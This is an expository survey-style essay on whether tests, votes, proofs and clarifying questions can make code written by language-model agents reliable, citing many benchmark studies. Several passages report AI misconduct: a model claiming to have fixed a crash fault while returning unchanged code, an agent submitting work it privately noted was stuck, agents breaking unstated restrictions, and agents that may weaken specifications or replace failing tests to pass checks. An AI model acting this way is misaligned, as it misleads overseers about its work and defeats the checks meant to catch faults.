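*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with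 those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. To explain the shared faults, Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem might be harder than others for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already cleared of ambiguities.

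Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had concluded that such a system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, but it did not reject the method altogether.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent system did not remove the overlap.

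The most common mistake was again geometrical. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 4.25. A program that made this mistake would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

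Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful, since the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the 387 comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two good programs can outvote. The shared mistakes were much harder to remove. Ranked from best to worst, the single program at the 95th percentile failed 429 times, and the group of three at the same percentile failed 419 times.

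The agents in the replication at least ran on different models, whereas in Cai and colleagues' prototype one model writes all the versions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces the benefit of voting, using 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so rewording the prompt is a poor substitute for using a second model. The best pair of models (0.97) did no better than the best single model (0.98). Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

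It is unclear whether better models will make voting more effective. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, strong models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, although each model kept repeating its own mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models agreed more often in their errors. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The contest problems in Nogueira and colleagues' study are closer than multiple-choice questions to what a self-extending system does, but they have precise specifications. A vague request leaves more room for a common misreading, so these results probably understate how often models make the same mistake.

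### How much a passed test is worth

A test with a known answer avoids the problem of counting votes, but most tests sample only a few of the possible inputs. One of the students' programs used the wrong coordinate in a calculation and failed on 1,297 of the million inputs. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests with a probability of

(1 − 0.001297)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77.

It takes 299 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching a program that fails on one input in a hundred, and almost 3,000 if it fails on one in a thousand. Well-chosen tests can do better than random ones, but a handful of them cannot rule out rare failures.

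How far a pass should raise one's confidence also depends on how good the code was to begin with. Let c be the share of candidate programs that are correct and d the fault detection rate of the tests. If correct programs always pass, the probability that an accepted program is correct is

P(correct | passed) = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d)).

In an illustrative example not drawn from any system, 80 of 100 candidate programs are correct. Tests that catch 25% of the 20 faulty programs let 15 through, so 80 of the 95 accepted programs, or about 84%, are correct. That is barely better than the 80% from installing everything untested. Tests that catch 95% let only one faulty program through, so 80 of 81 accepted programs, or about 99%, are correct. The number of passed tests is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct until someone has measured how many faulty programs the same tests would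 catch.

The same tests give less assurance on difficult requests. If 20% of the candidates are correct and the tests catch 95% of the faulty ones, only 83% of the accepted programs are correct. A system that tries again after each rejection, as SelfEvolve does up to six times, makes its later attempts mostly on difficult requests. Code that passes on the fifth attempt therefore deserves less trust than code that passes on the first.

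The detection rate also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose 10 of the 20 faulty programs contain a misreading that the test writer shares, and the tests catch none of these. If the tests catch 95% of the other 10, the overall detection rate is 47.5%, and about 88% of the accepted programs are correct. Catching all of the other 10 would raise the share of correct programs only to about 89% (80 of 90).

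Finally, a correct program can fail because a test is wrong. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests from descriptions of functions, before any code existed. Even when the most common of several answers was chosen for each test, only 51% to 77% of the tests agreed with a correct solution. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, the most common problem, found in 28, was that the test required behaviour nobody had requested. Another 15 were based on a misunderstanding of what the function was supposed to do.

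Their remedy is to check tests and programs against each other. The system runs all the programs on all the tests, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group the score

(number of tests passed) × √(number of programs in the group).

It then treats a program from the best group as correct and deletes the tests that this program fails. This raised the share of valid tests to between 84% and 91%. But if each test independently has a 90% chance of being valid, a correct program has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten tests in a set of ten. The validator must then either reject much correct code or sometimes accept code that fails a test.

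The method has the same weakness as the agreement rule. Three programs that share a misreading and pass eight tests score 8 × √3 ≈ 13.9, while two correct programs that pass nine tests score 9 × √2 ≈ 12.7. The system would keep the wrong behaviour and delete any test that contradicts it. Taherkhani and colleagues' results suggest that this is uncommon on their problems, but when it happens, the wrong programs pass every remaining test.

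### How small risks add up

At SelfEvolve's success rate, ten requests in a row would probably include a failure. Much smaller risks add up in the same way over more changes. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking something, independently of the others, 100 changes all succeed with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so it is more likely than not that at least one of them breaks something. The odds reach one half after 69 changes. To keep a 95% chance that all 100 succeed, the risk per change would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

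Even with the good tests in the example above, where 80 of every 81 accepted functions are correct, the probability that 100 accepted functions are all correct is 29%.

Real changes are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too low or too high, depending on how the changes are connected. If many functions fail for the same reason, such as a faulty function they all use, the failures come together, and the chance of having none is higher than 37% even though the average number of failures stays the same. The risk may also rise as the program grows, because each new function can break more old ones. Suppose the first change has a risk of 0.02%, the second 0.04%, and so on. After 100 changes, the chance that all have succeeded is about 36%, almost the same as with a constant risk of 1%. After 200, it is about 2%, compared with 13% for the constant risk.

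### What a formal proof covers

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A formal proof covers every input at once by showing through logical steps that the code satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the result must be. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

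Formal verification suits language models in one respect, because a program can check their proofs mechanically. Finding a proof can be hard, since no general procedure can decide for every program whether it is correct. But an agent can write the code and the proof together, read the checker's error messages and try again. A mistake in the proof does no harm because the checker rejects it. In SelfEvolve, by contrast, a language model judges the test results and can accept code that it should have rejected.

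The result is only as good as the specification. Suppose a user asks the expense tracker for a table by category. Let T(c) be the total that the table shows for category c. One might specify that the category totals must add up to the sum of all expenses:

Σ T(c) = sum of all expenses.

A program that puts every expense under "other" satisfies this condition for every possible list of expenses, and one can prove it. A better specification requires that, for each category c,

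T(c) = sum of the expenses whose category is c.

This excludes the faulty program, but a program that adds up the whole year's expenses still satisfies it, even if the user wanted only September's. A proof rules out the student's wrong coordinate and the oversized circle if the specification describes the geometry correctly, but it does not rule out the Beijing clock if the specification also defines "tomorrow" by Beijing time.

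A proof also rests on assumptions about everything outside the code. No proof about weather_forecast.py can show that the public weather service sends correct data or will keep the same format next month. Within the program, stated assumptions can help catch regressions. If the proof of the expense summary assumes a file with four columns, the checker can block installation of a later function that adds a fifth, even if no one has written a test for that change.

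The prototypes do not yet work this way, although Cai and colleagues plan to use formal methods in the future, especially for safety-critical software. Someone would also have to write the specifications. If the agent writes them itself, it may weaken a condition until the proof succeeds, much as SelfEvolve can replace a test that the code fails. A person could review the specification, which would often be shorter than the code, but an end user who cannot read code may not be able to read a formula either. Without such a review, mistakes in specifications accumulate like any others. If each specification has a 1% chance of misstating the request, independently of the others, the chance that 100 proved functions all do what their users wanted is again about 37%.

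## Experiments on whether agents understand the request

A function can pass its tests, or even come with a proof, and still not be what the user wanted. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that supplies two whole numbers and asks for "the square of A + B". If A is 2 and B is 3, this can mean (A + B)², which is 25, or A² + B, which is 7. If an agent chooses A² + B, its code and its tests will agree on 7 even if the user wanted 25.

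Understanding therefore sets a ceiling on everything that follows. If an agent understands a request with probability u, and then delivers correct code with probability b, the chance of success (apart from lucky mistakes) is

P(success) = u × b ≤ u.

More tests written by the same agent can raise b but not u. If u is 0.8, one request in five produces the wrong function, however good the tests are. Several research groups have studied how well agents understand requests by giving them incomplete ones and letting them ask questions.

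### Three ways a request can be unclear

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Missing information:** a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop has to be.
- **Ambiguity:** a request mentions "countries in the Middle East", and people draw up that list differently.
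- **Contradiction:** a request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Many gaps become visible only after work starts. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the request. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the request often contains both conflicting statements.

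In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 89% of short programming problems after clarification but only 9% when the requests were left unclear. It solved 7% of problems with vague words such as "clean up", 10% of those with missing goals and 10% of those with missing technical conditions. The researchers had deliberately removed or blurred important details, so unclear everyday requests probably reduce the success rate less.

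### Questioning a client, then building alone

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far asking questions can close such gaps in paid work. They built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelancing platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of project files, and it can question a client played by a second agent that knows the complete requirements. A third agent checks the client's replies before the coding agent sees them. The coding agent may ask as many questions as it likes, but it gets no further help once it decides to stop asking.

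Two separate runs then start from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, and the task counts as a success only if the result passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about the requirements (512 across all tasks), and a judging model gives each answer one point, half a point or none. The runs have to be separate because a question, for example about which cancellations qualify for a refund, could alert the agent to a rule it had missed.

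| Model | Tasks that passed every test | Score on questions about requirements | Individual requirements that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 82.2% |
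| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Even the best model failed to deliver a third of the projects. The success rates have margins of error of about nine or ten percentage points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tasks and tests, which may have favoured it.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions to measure how much the questions helped. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 tasks without asking anything, 49 after questioning the client, and 75 when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5, 39 and 71. Roughly half of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures after questioning therefore came from information it had failed to obtain or absorb, which its own tests would not have supplied.

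The agents usually stopped asking questions too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the remaining requirements from the project files.

Agents sometimes understood a requirement but wrote code that did not meet it. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the corresponding tests in 86% to 91% of cases, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that the program should reject malformed data, but its code converted an invalid empty input into a valid empty list and reported no error.

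### Noticing that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divide clarification into three skills that can be measured separately: noticing that something is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of problems in real Python projects. GPT-4o also played the person who had reported each problem, with access to the full report.

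To measure the first skill, they gave six models a mixture of full and shortened reports. The models almost never asked questions unless explicitly invited to. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the shortened reports. When the instructions called questions critical to success, that figure was 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any instructions. Once encouraged, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for more than 90% of both full and shortened reports, so its questions didn't indicate whether information was missing.

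These models are now old, but newer ones had similar trouble in Trinh and colleagues' tasks. No model asked about more than 36% of the gaps in the programming tasks. Given all the information, the four models solved between 67% and 91% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, the best result was 39% on database tasks and 9% on programming tasks. Part of the drop is because the researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing.

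More reasoning does not seem to make agents much more likely to ask about missing details. Fang and colleagues tested six models on 419 programming problems from which they had deleted one to three necessary details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time, so an agent that notices one missing detail may still proceed without the other.

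Unstated restrictions are especially easy to miss because an agent can finish the work without following them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, with more than 20,000 runs. In one task, the agent had to set a folder's access permissions without reading certain protected files. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and nearly always followed the restrictions. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished 77.5%, but every finished run broke at least one restriction.

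This total failure is weak evidence of how often agents would fail elsewhere, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it, and the researchers had placed forbidden shortcuts within reach. The fact that the agents rarely asked what they were allowed to do is more informative. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had led to complete information, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the restrictions were missing.

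### Asking a useful question

*ClarEval* mainly tests how well agents ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Chang took 750 short programming problems and made three unclear versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven coding agents then questioned a user whose answers followed a fixed script. Because the instructions encouraged all of the agents to ask, the results don't show whether they would have thought to do so on their own.

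In their first message, the agents covered 77% to 87% of the main points that needed clarifying. The differences were much larger over a whole conversation, where GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical conditions and CodeLlama-70B only 39%. Li, Wu and Chang also recorded how many exchanges it took to settle each condition. GPT5-Coder needed 1.5 on average and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data and ask about the sort order only after getting an answer. CodeLlama-70B averaged only 1.6 because the average leaves out conditions that an agent never clarified.

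Asking useful questions also depends on what an agent has found out for itself. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked about four questions per problem, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code, and got only slightly more information than Claude. Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

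How well an agent clarifies a request depends on its scaffold as well as its model. GPT-5 recovered 40% of the missing conditions in *ClarEval* when it ran in the Aider scaffold and 75% in OpenAI's Codex. Huang and colleagues tested four scaffolds and found that agents asked questions in 27% of runs with unclear instructions in one scaffold, compared with 9% to 11% in the others. The developer of a self-extending system can therefore influence how often it asks for clarification without training a new model.

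### Using the answer

An agent can receive the right answer to its question and still build the wrong thing. In *SWE-Clar*, the models wrongly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions and compared the results with those for full reports. When they had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. Qwen 3 Coder solved slightly fewer tasks when the user told it which files to change (52%, against 55% without this information), and it often searched the code again anyway.

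The problem grows with the size of the project. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages from vague requests about 4% as long as the full requirements. An agent could ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, who answered only from prepared records. Tests then compared the new program's output with the original's. Of six models, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases (38.2%), followed by GPT-5.5 (37.2%). MiniMax-M2.5 passed 0.8%. No model got more than 13 of the 480 projects entirely right.

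Learning more about the requirements did not reliably lead to better programs. GPT-5.5 asked about 74% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 about 70%, yet Claude Opus 4.8 passed slightly more tests. Peng and colleagues varied the number of questions for one model, GLM-5.1, on 50 of the smaller projects. It passed 23% of the test cases with 8 questions, 37% with 16 and 34% with 24. It uncovered more requirements with 24 questions than with 8, but it may not have been able to keep track of the additional answers.

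Giving the agent examples it could run helped most. When Peng and colleagues put files of sample inputs and correct outputs in the project folder, GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it uncovered slightly fewer requirements than before. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, but having them as files let it check its code immediately. The examples also came from the original program rather than from the agent's reading of the request, so a failed example could reveal a misreading that the agent's own tests would miss. A user who cannot write a specification may still be able to supply a few such examples.

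### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Each question interrupts the user, while each guess may produce the wrong function. Suppose an agent's guess is right with probability g, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − g) × L > c.

If answering a question takes the user one minute and fixing a wrong function takes 30, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. Without code review, a mistake may go unnoticed and do much more harm than 30 minutes of lost time, so the threshold should be even lower. *ReqEvolve*'s agent answers its own questions, so it never interrupts the user with them, but each answer is a guess.

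The rule assumes that the agent can tell when it is guessing and what to ask. In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, only 26% to 57% of the models' questions concerned a real gap, so many of them would have interrupted the user needlessly. An agent may also stay silent when it is unsure. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work without resolving the problem.

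Training can change this balance. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, a reward of 0.3 for every question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for every irrelevant or repeated one. Counting only these two amounts, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real gap. The model also received a reward that depended on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa.

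A wrong guess does more harm the longer the agent builds on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from each task and supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. In one group of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail of the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. If the detail arrived after a tenth of the work, the rate was 78%, almost as high as with complete instructions. After 30% of the work it was 50%, and after 70% the detail no longer helped. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway, but agents that received it near the end succeeded less often than agents that never received it (25% against 33%).

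When agents could choose whether and when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 300 further sessions with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared agents that had to finish asking questions before coding with agents that could ask at any time. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49 tasks when it had to ask first, but only 26 otherwise. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39 and 13 under the same conditions. The researchers suggest that new answers became mixed up with old assumptions and half-finished code. This seems to conflict with Trinh and colleagues' finding that many gaps appear only during the work, but the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the project files before they asked. Both results are compatible with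 an agent that explores first, then asks, then writes code.

### Clients who already know what they want

Simulated users have become common in these experiments for practical reasons. *ClarifyGPT* (2023), an early system that asked questions before writing code, was first tested with ten people. Its developers then switched to simulated answers because trials with people were expensive and hard to repeat. A simulated user is always available and has a complete list of requirements. It may also be more cooperative than a real user, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge.

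Even such a client makes mistakes. The checking agent in *SWE-Clar* sent back the client's replies to 561 of 4,418 questions for revision, and 46% of those replies changed from wrong to right. Ordinary users have no one to check their replies, so success rates after questioning may be lower for them than in the experiment.

Real users often find out what they want by trying the result. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. Some clients also changed their minds. *SWE-Clar* used only the final version of each requirement, so its agents never had to deal with a change. Benchmarks that reveal requirements in stages come closer to testing this.

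Because the requirements are fixed, the experiments also leave out user feedback, an advantage that self-extending software has in practice. Users can try a new function at once and say what is wrong with it, which may correct some misunderstandings that no question revealed. But users can only report mistakes they can see, and a user in London who checks the forecast only at noon would never see the one caused by the Beijing clock.

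## Experiments on tests and repairs written by language models

Users will not notice every fault, so a self-extending system depends on its validator's tests to catch the rest. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that models catch fewer faulty programs when they write tests after the code, which is the natural order for an agent that has just written a function. Tests written from the task description caught about 25% of faulty programs, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%.

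### What the test writer can see

Konstantinou and colleagues needed faults of the kind that models make, so they had models write ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python tasks. The collections ranged from basic exercises to problems that use outside libraries. They ran the solutions on the tests supplied with the collections and kept programs that gave a wrong result at least once. They left out programs that crashed, because a validator can notice a crash without knowing the right answer.

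They then removed the easy faults. If a program i fails Fᵢ of the T supplied tests, its difficulty is

D(i) = 1 − Fᵢ/T,

so a program that fails 3 of 30 tests scores 0.9. They discarded programs that failed more than half of the tests and kept only the most difficult one for each task. Detection rates for an ordinary mixture of faults would therefore be higher than 25% and 14%.

Five models wrote the tests: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model worked from the task description alone, from the code alone, or from both, always in a new conversation. It could correct tests that did not run, but it could not revise tests that the program failed. Many test-writing tools do revise such tests, and so they discard the ones that expose a fault.

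Adding the code to the task description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by another 1.9 points on average, a difference that was not significant for any model. Once the models had the code, they apparently made little use of the description. In the weather example, a model that reads a program with a Beijing clock might write a test that requires a London forecast requested on the evening of 3 May to be for 5 May.

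Prompting the models to work more carefully did not solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues had them summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their finished tests against a series of questions. The detection rate was still 13 to 16 percentage points lower than when the models wrote tests from the task description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults.

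The figures of 25% and 14% come from a comparison that imitates an ordinary coding session. In one condition, the user asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the original request and the faulty program, presented as the model's own answer. In the other, the model started a new conversation with only the task description. All five models did better in the new conversation.

End users' requests are often vaguer than these descriptions, so the researchers also weakened the descriptions of the basic exercises in three ways. Models given only a weakened description still caught 11 to 14 points more faults than models also given the code. This is encouraging, but a model can often infer the purpose of a basic exercise from a few words, and inferring the purpose of an unusual request is harder.

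Hiding the code improves the tests, but even the better detection rate is low. As the earlier calculation showed, programs that pass tests with a detection rate of 25% are only slightly more likely to be correct than untested ones.

### Triggering a fault without detecting it

A test can trigger a fault in a program and still pass. Konstantinou and colleagues count a fault as triggered if the test's input makes the faulty program and a correct reference program give different outputs. They count it as detected only if the test also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one.

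Any test that requests tomorrow's forecast for London at 8 p.m. on 3 May triggers the Beijing clock fault. If the test expects 4 May, it detects the fault. If it expects 5 May, the faulty program passes. If it expects 3 May, the faulty and correct programs both fail, so the failure doesn't help identify the correct one.

Tests written from the task description detected the most faults, although they often triggered the fewest. Seeing the code seems to help a model choose inputs that trigger faults but to mislead it about the correct results. This is an inference, since the researchers did not check the expected results directly, but it fits their data better than the other explanations they examined, test count and coverage.

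### Why high coverage says so little

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. It averaged between 95.7% and 99.2% for tests written from the task description, and between 95.2% and 98.8% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. It was usually lower when a model had only the code, falling to 82.8% for GPT-5-mini. Coverage differed too little between the first two conditions to explain why the tests from one caught so many more faults. A line counts as covered even if the test expects the wrong result from it.

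Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined whether tests with higher coverage catch more real faults. They collected 101,123 tests written by 11 models for 318 functions from 17 Java projects, each in a faulty and a repaired version. When the models were given the repaired version, those with higher branch coverage (the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run) also wrote tests that caught more of the original faults, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. The correlation was weak when the models were given the faulty version. It was also weak among different sets of tests by the same model, even with the repaired code.

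One example is a function that compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if Java stores the two in different formats, but the faulty version reports that they differ. A model given the faulty version wrote a test requiring them to differ, and the same model wrote a test requiring them to be equal when given the repaired version. Both tests run the comparison, so coverage cannot show which test is wrong.

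New, unreviewed code may be incorrect, so when a validator tests it, high coverage is weak evidence that the tests would expose a fault.

### Tests that protect a fault

A test that expects the wrong result causes further problems when someone repairs the program, because the corrected code fails the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls such tests fault-enforcing and measures how often a model writes them in real projects.

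One experiment used 145 changes that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. The researchers introduced small faults into the changed code, for instance by reversing a comparison, and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could expose. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code and the faulty new code, and had up to six turns to write a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

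Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the resulting tests enforced the fault, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The others passed on both the faulty and the correct version or failed on both. Generated regression tests are usually accepted only if the current code passes them. That rule would have discarded all of the revealing tests, which the researchers kept only to count them. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

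Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later changes for a median of four to nine months. At the end, 83% to 91% of them still enforced their fault, and nearly all the others had dropped out because developers had rewritten the relevant code. The developers' own later tests exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a system where nobody reads the tests, an agent that corrected such a fault would see a regression test fail and might put the fault back, though the experiment did not test this.

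The model in this experiment may have been easier to mislead because it had no separate statement of what the new code was for. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Tiancheng Ma (2026) gave five models written requirements covering ten real Java faults, and the expected results the models wrote agreed more often with the requirement than with the program. But Ma wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its repair, so it described exactly the behaviour that had gone wrong. Few users would happen to describe that behaviour before the agent got it wrong.

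### More tests of the same kind

A test suite can also miss faults because its tests all look for similar ones. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes that models and people make on programming-contest problems. People's mistakes were much more varied than the models', which clustered together. Test suites built mainly from model-written material missed human mistakes far more often than model mistakes.

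Agents that extend existing applications have to work with code that people wrote, so the tests for those applications still need to catch typical human mistakes. That need may be small if agents write all of a program's code. The tests in LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, also miss faults in many model-written programs. The researchers submitted models' solutions that had passed all of these tests to the contest site LeetCode, whose tests rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

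Adding tests of the same kind brings less and less. If the average correlation between the faults that different tests catch is ρ, then n tests are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests. Suppose that each test has a 10% chance of catching a certain faulty program, and that ρ is 0.05. Fifty tests are then worth about 14.5 independent ones and catch the program with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁴·⁵, or 78%. However many tests the system adds, they are never worth more than 1/ρ = 20 independent ones, which limits the probability to 88%. Ma and colleagues saw the same levelling off when they generated large numbers of random inputs for real contest problems.

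To fix this, they showed the model both correct solutions and failed attempts written by people, so that it could work out what tends to go wrong. The resulting tests caught 90.6% of the faulty programs, but they caught every known faulty program for only 32.6% of the problems. Each problem had about 37 such programs on average. A new self-extending system has no collection of past failures, but it could build one from the faults its users report.

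### Changes that passed the tests but were wrong

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how well the tests that people have written over many years for established projects catch models' mistakes. They selected 212 small commits, or recorded code changes, from eight projects in C. For each one, they started from the version before the commit and asked a model to make the same change from the developer's description. They ran the project's tests on the result, and two doctoral students compared every model-written change with the developer's.

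GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, produced 143 changes on which the tests could run, and 124 of them passed. But in the seven projects that had tests, the students judged only 60 of its changes correct, including any that failed the tests, so at least 64 of the 124 passing changes, more than half, were wrong. The gap was largest in FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video. All 56 changes tested there passed, but only 10 of the 75 that GPT-4o wrote for the project were correct.

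A project's existing tests mostly check that old behaviour still works, and developers often fix a fault without adding a test for it, so a model can pass the tests without changing the code. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged in 15 cases. In one of them, its output included a claim to have fixed a fault that could crash the program. In a separate case, it repaired a memory leak in only one of the two places where the leak occurred.

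GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had only one attempt at each change, so its error rate is weak evidence about current agents. Tests that pass on the unrepaired program will also accept a repair that changes nothing, whichever model wrote it. A validator can close this gap by requiring at least one test that fails before the change and passes after it.

### Repair without evidence of a fault

An agent has to repair a function that a validator rejects, but it can also review code nobody has complained about and fix whatever it thinks is wrong. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly makes such unprompted fixes.

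The experiment used 20 contest problems and 40 C++ programs submitted for each, some correct and some faulty. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, were given a program and told that it might or might not contain bugs. They did not get the problem description, any test results or a record of earlier edits. Each edited program became the input for the next round. In one version, the model rewrote the whole file, and in the other it replaced one passage to fix the most important bug. After each round, tests hidden from the models determined whether the program was correct.

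The repair rate α is the probability that a faulty program becomes correct in one round, and the damage rate β is the probability that a correct program becomes faulty. The table shows both rates for runs without random variation in the model's output. The rates are averages over all rounds, so programs that started out correct also have a repair rate, which measures how often the model undid earlier damage.

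| Model and kind of edit | Started correct: repair | Started correct: damage | Started faulty: repair | Started faulty: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
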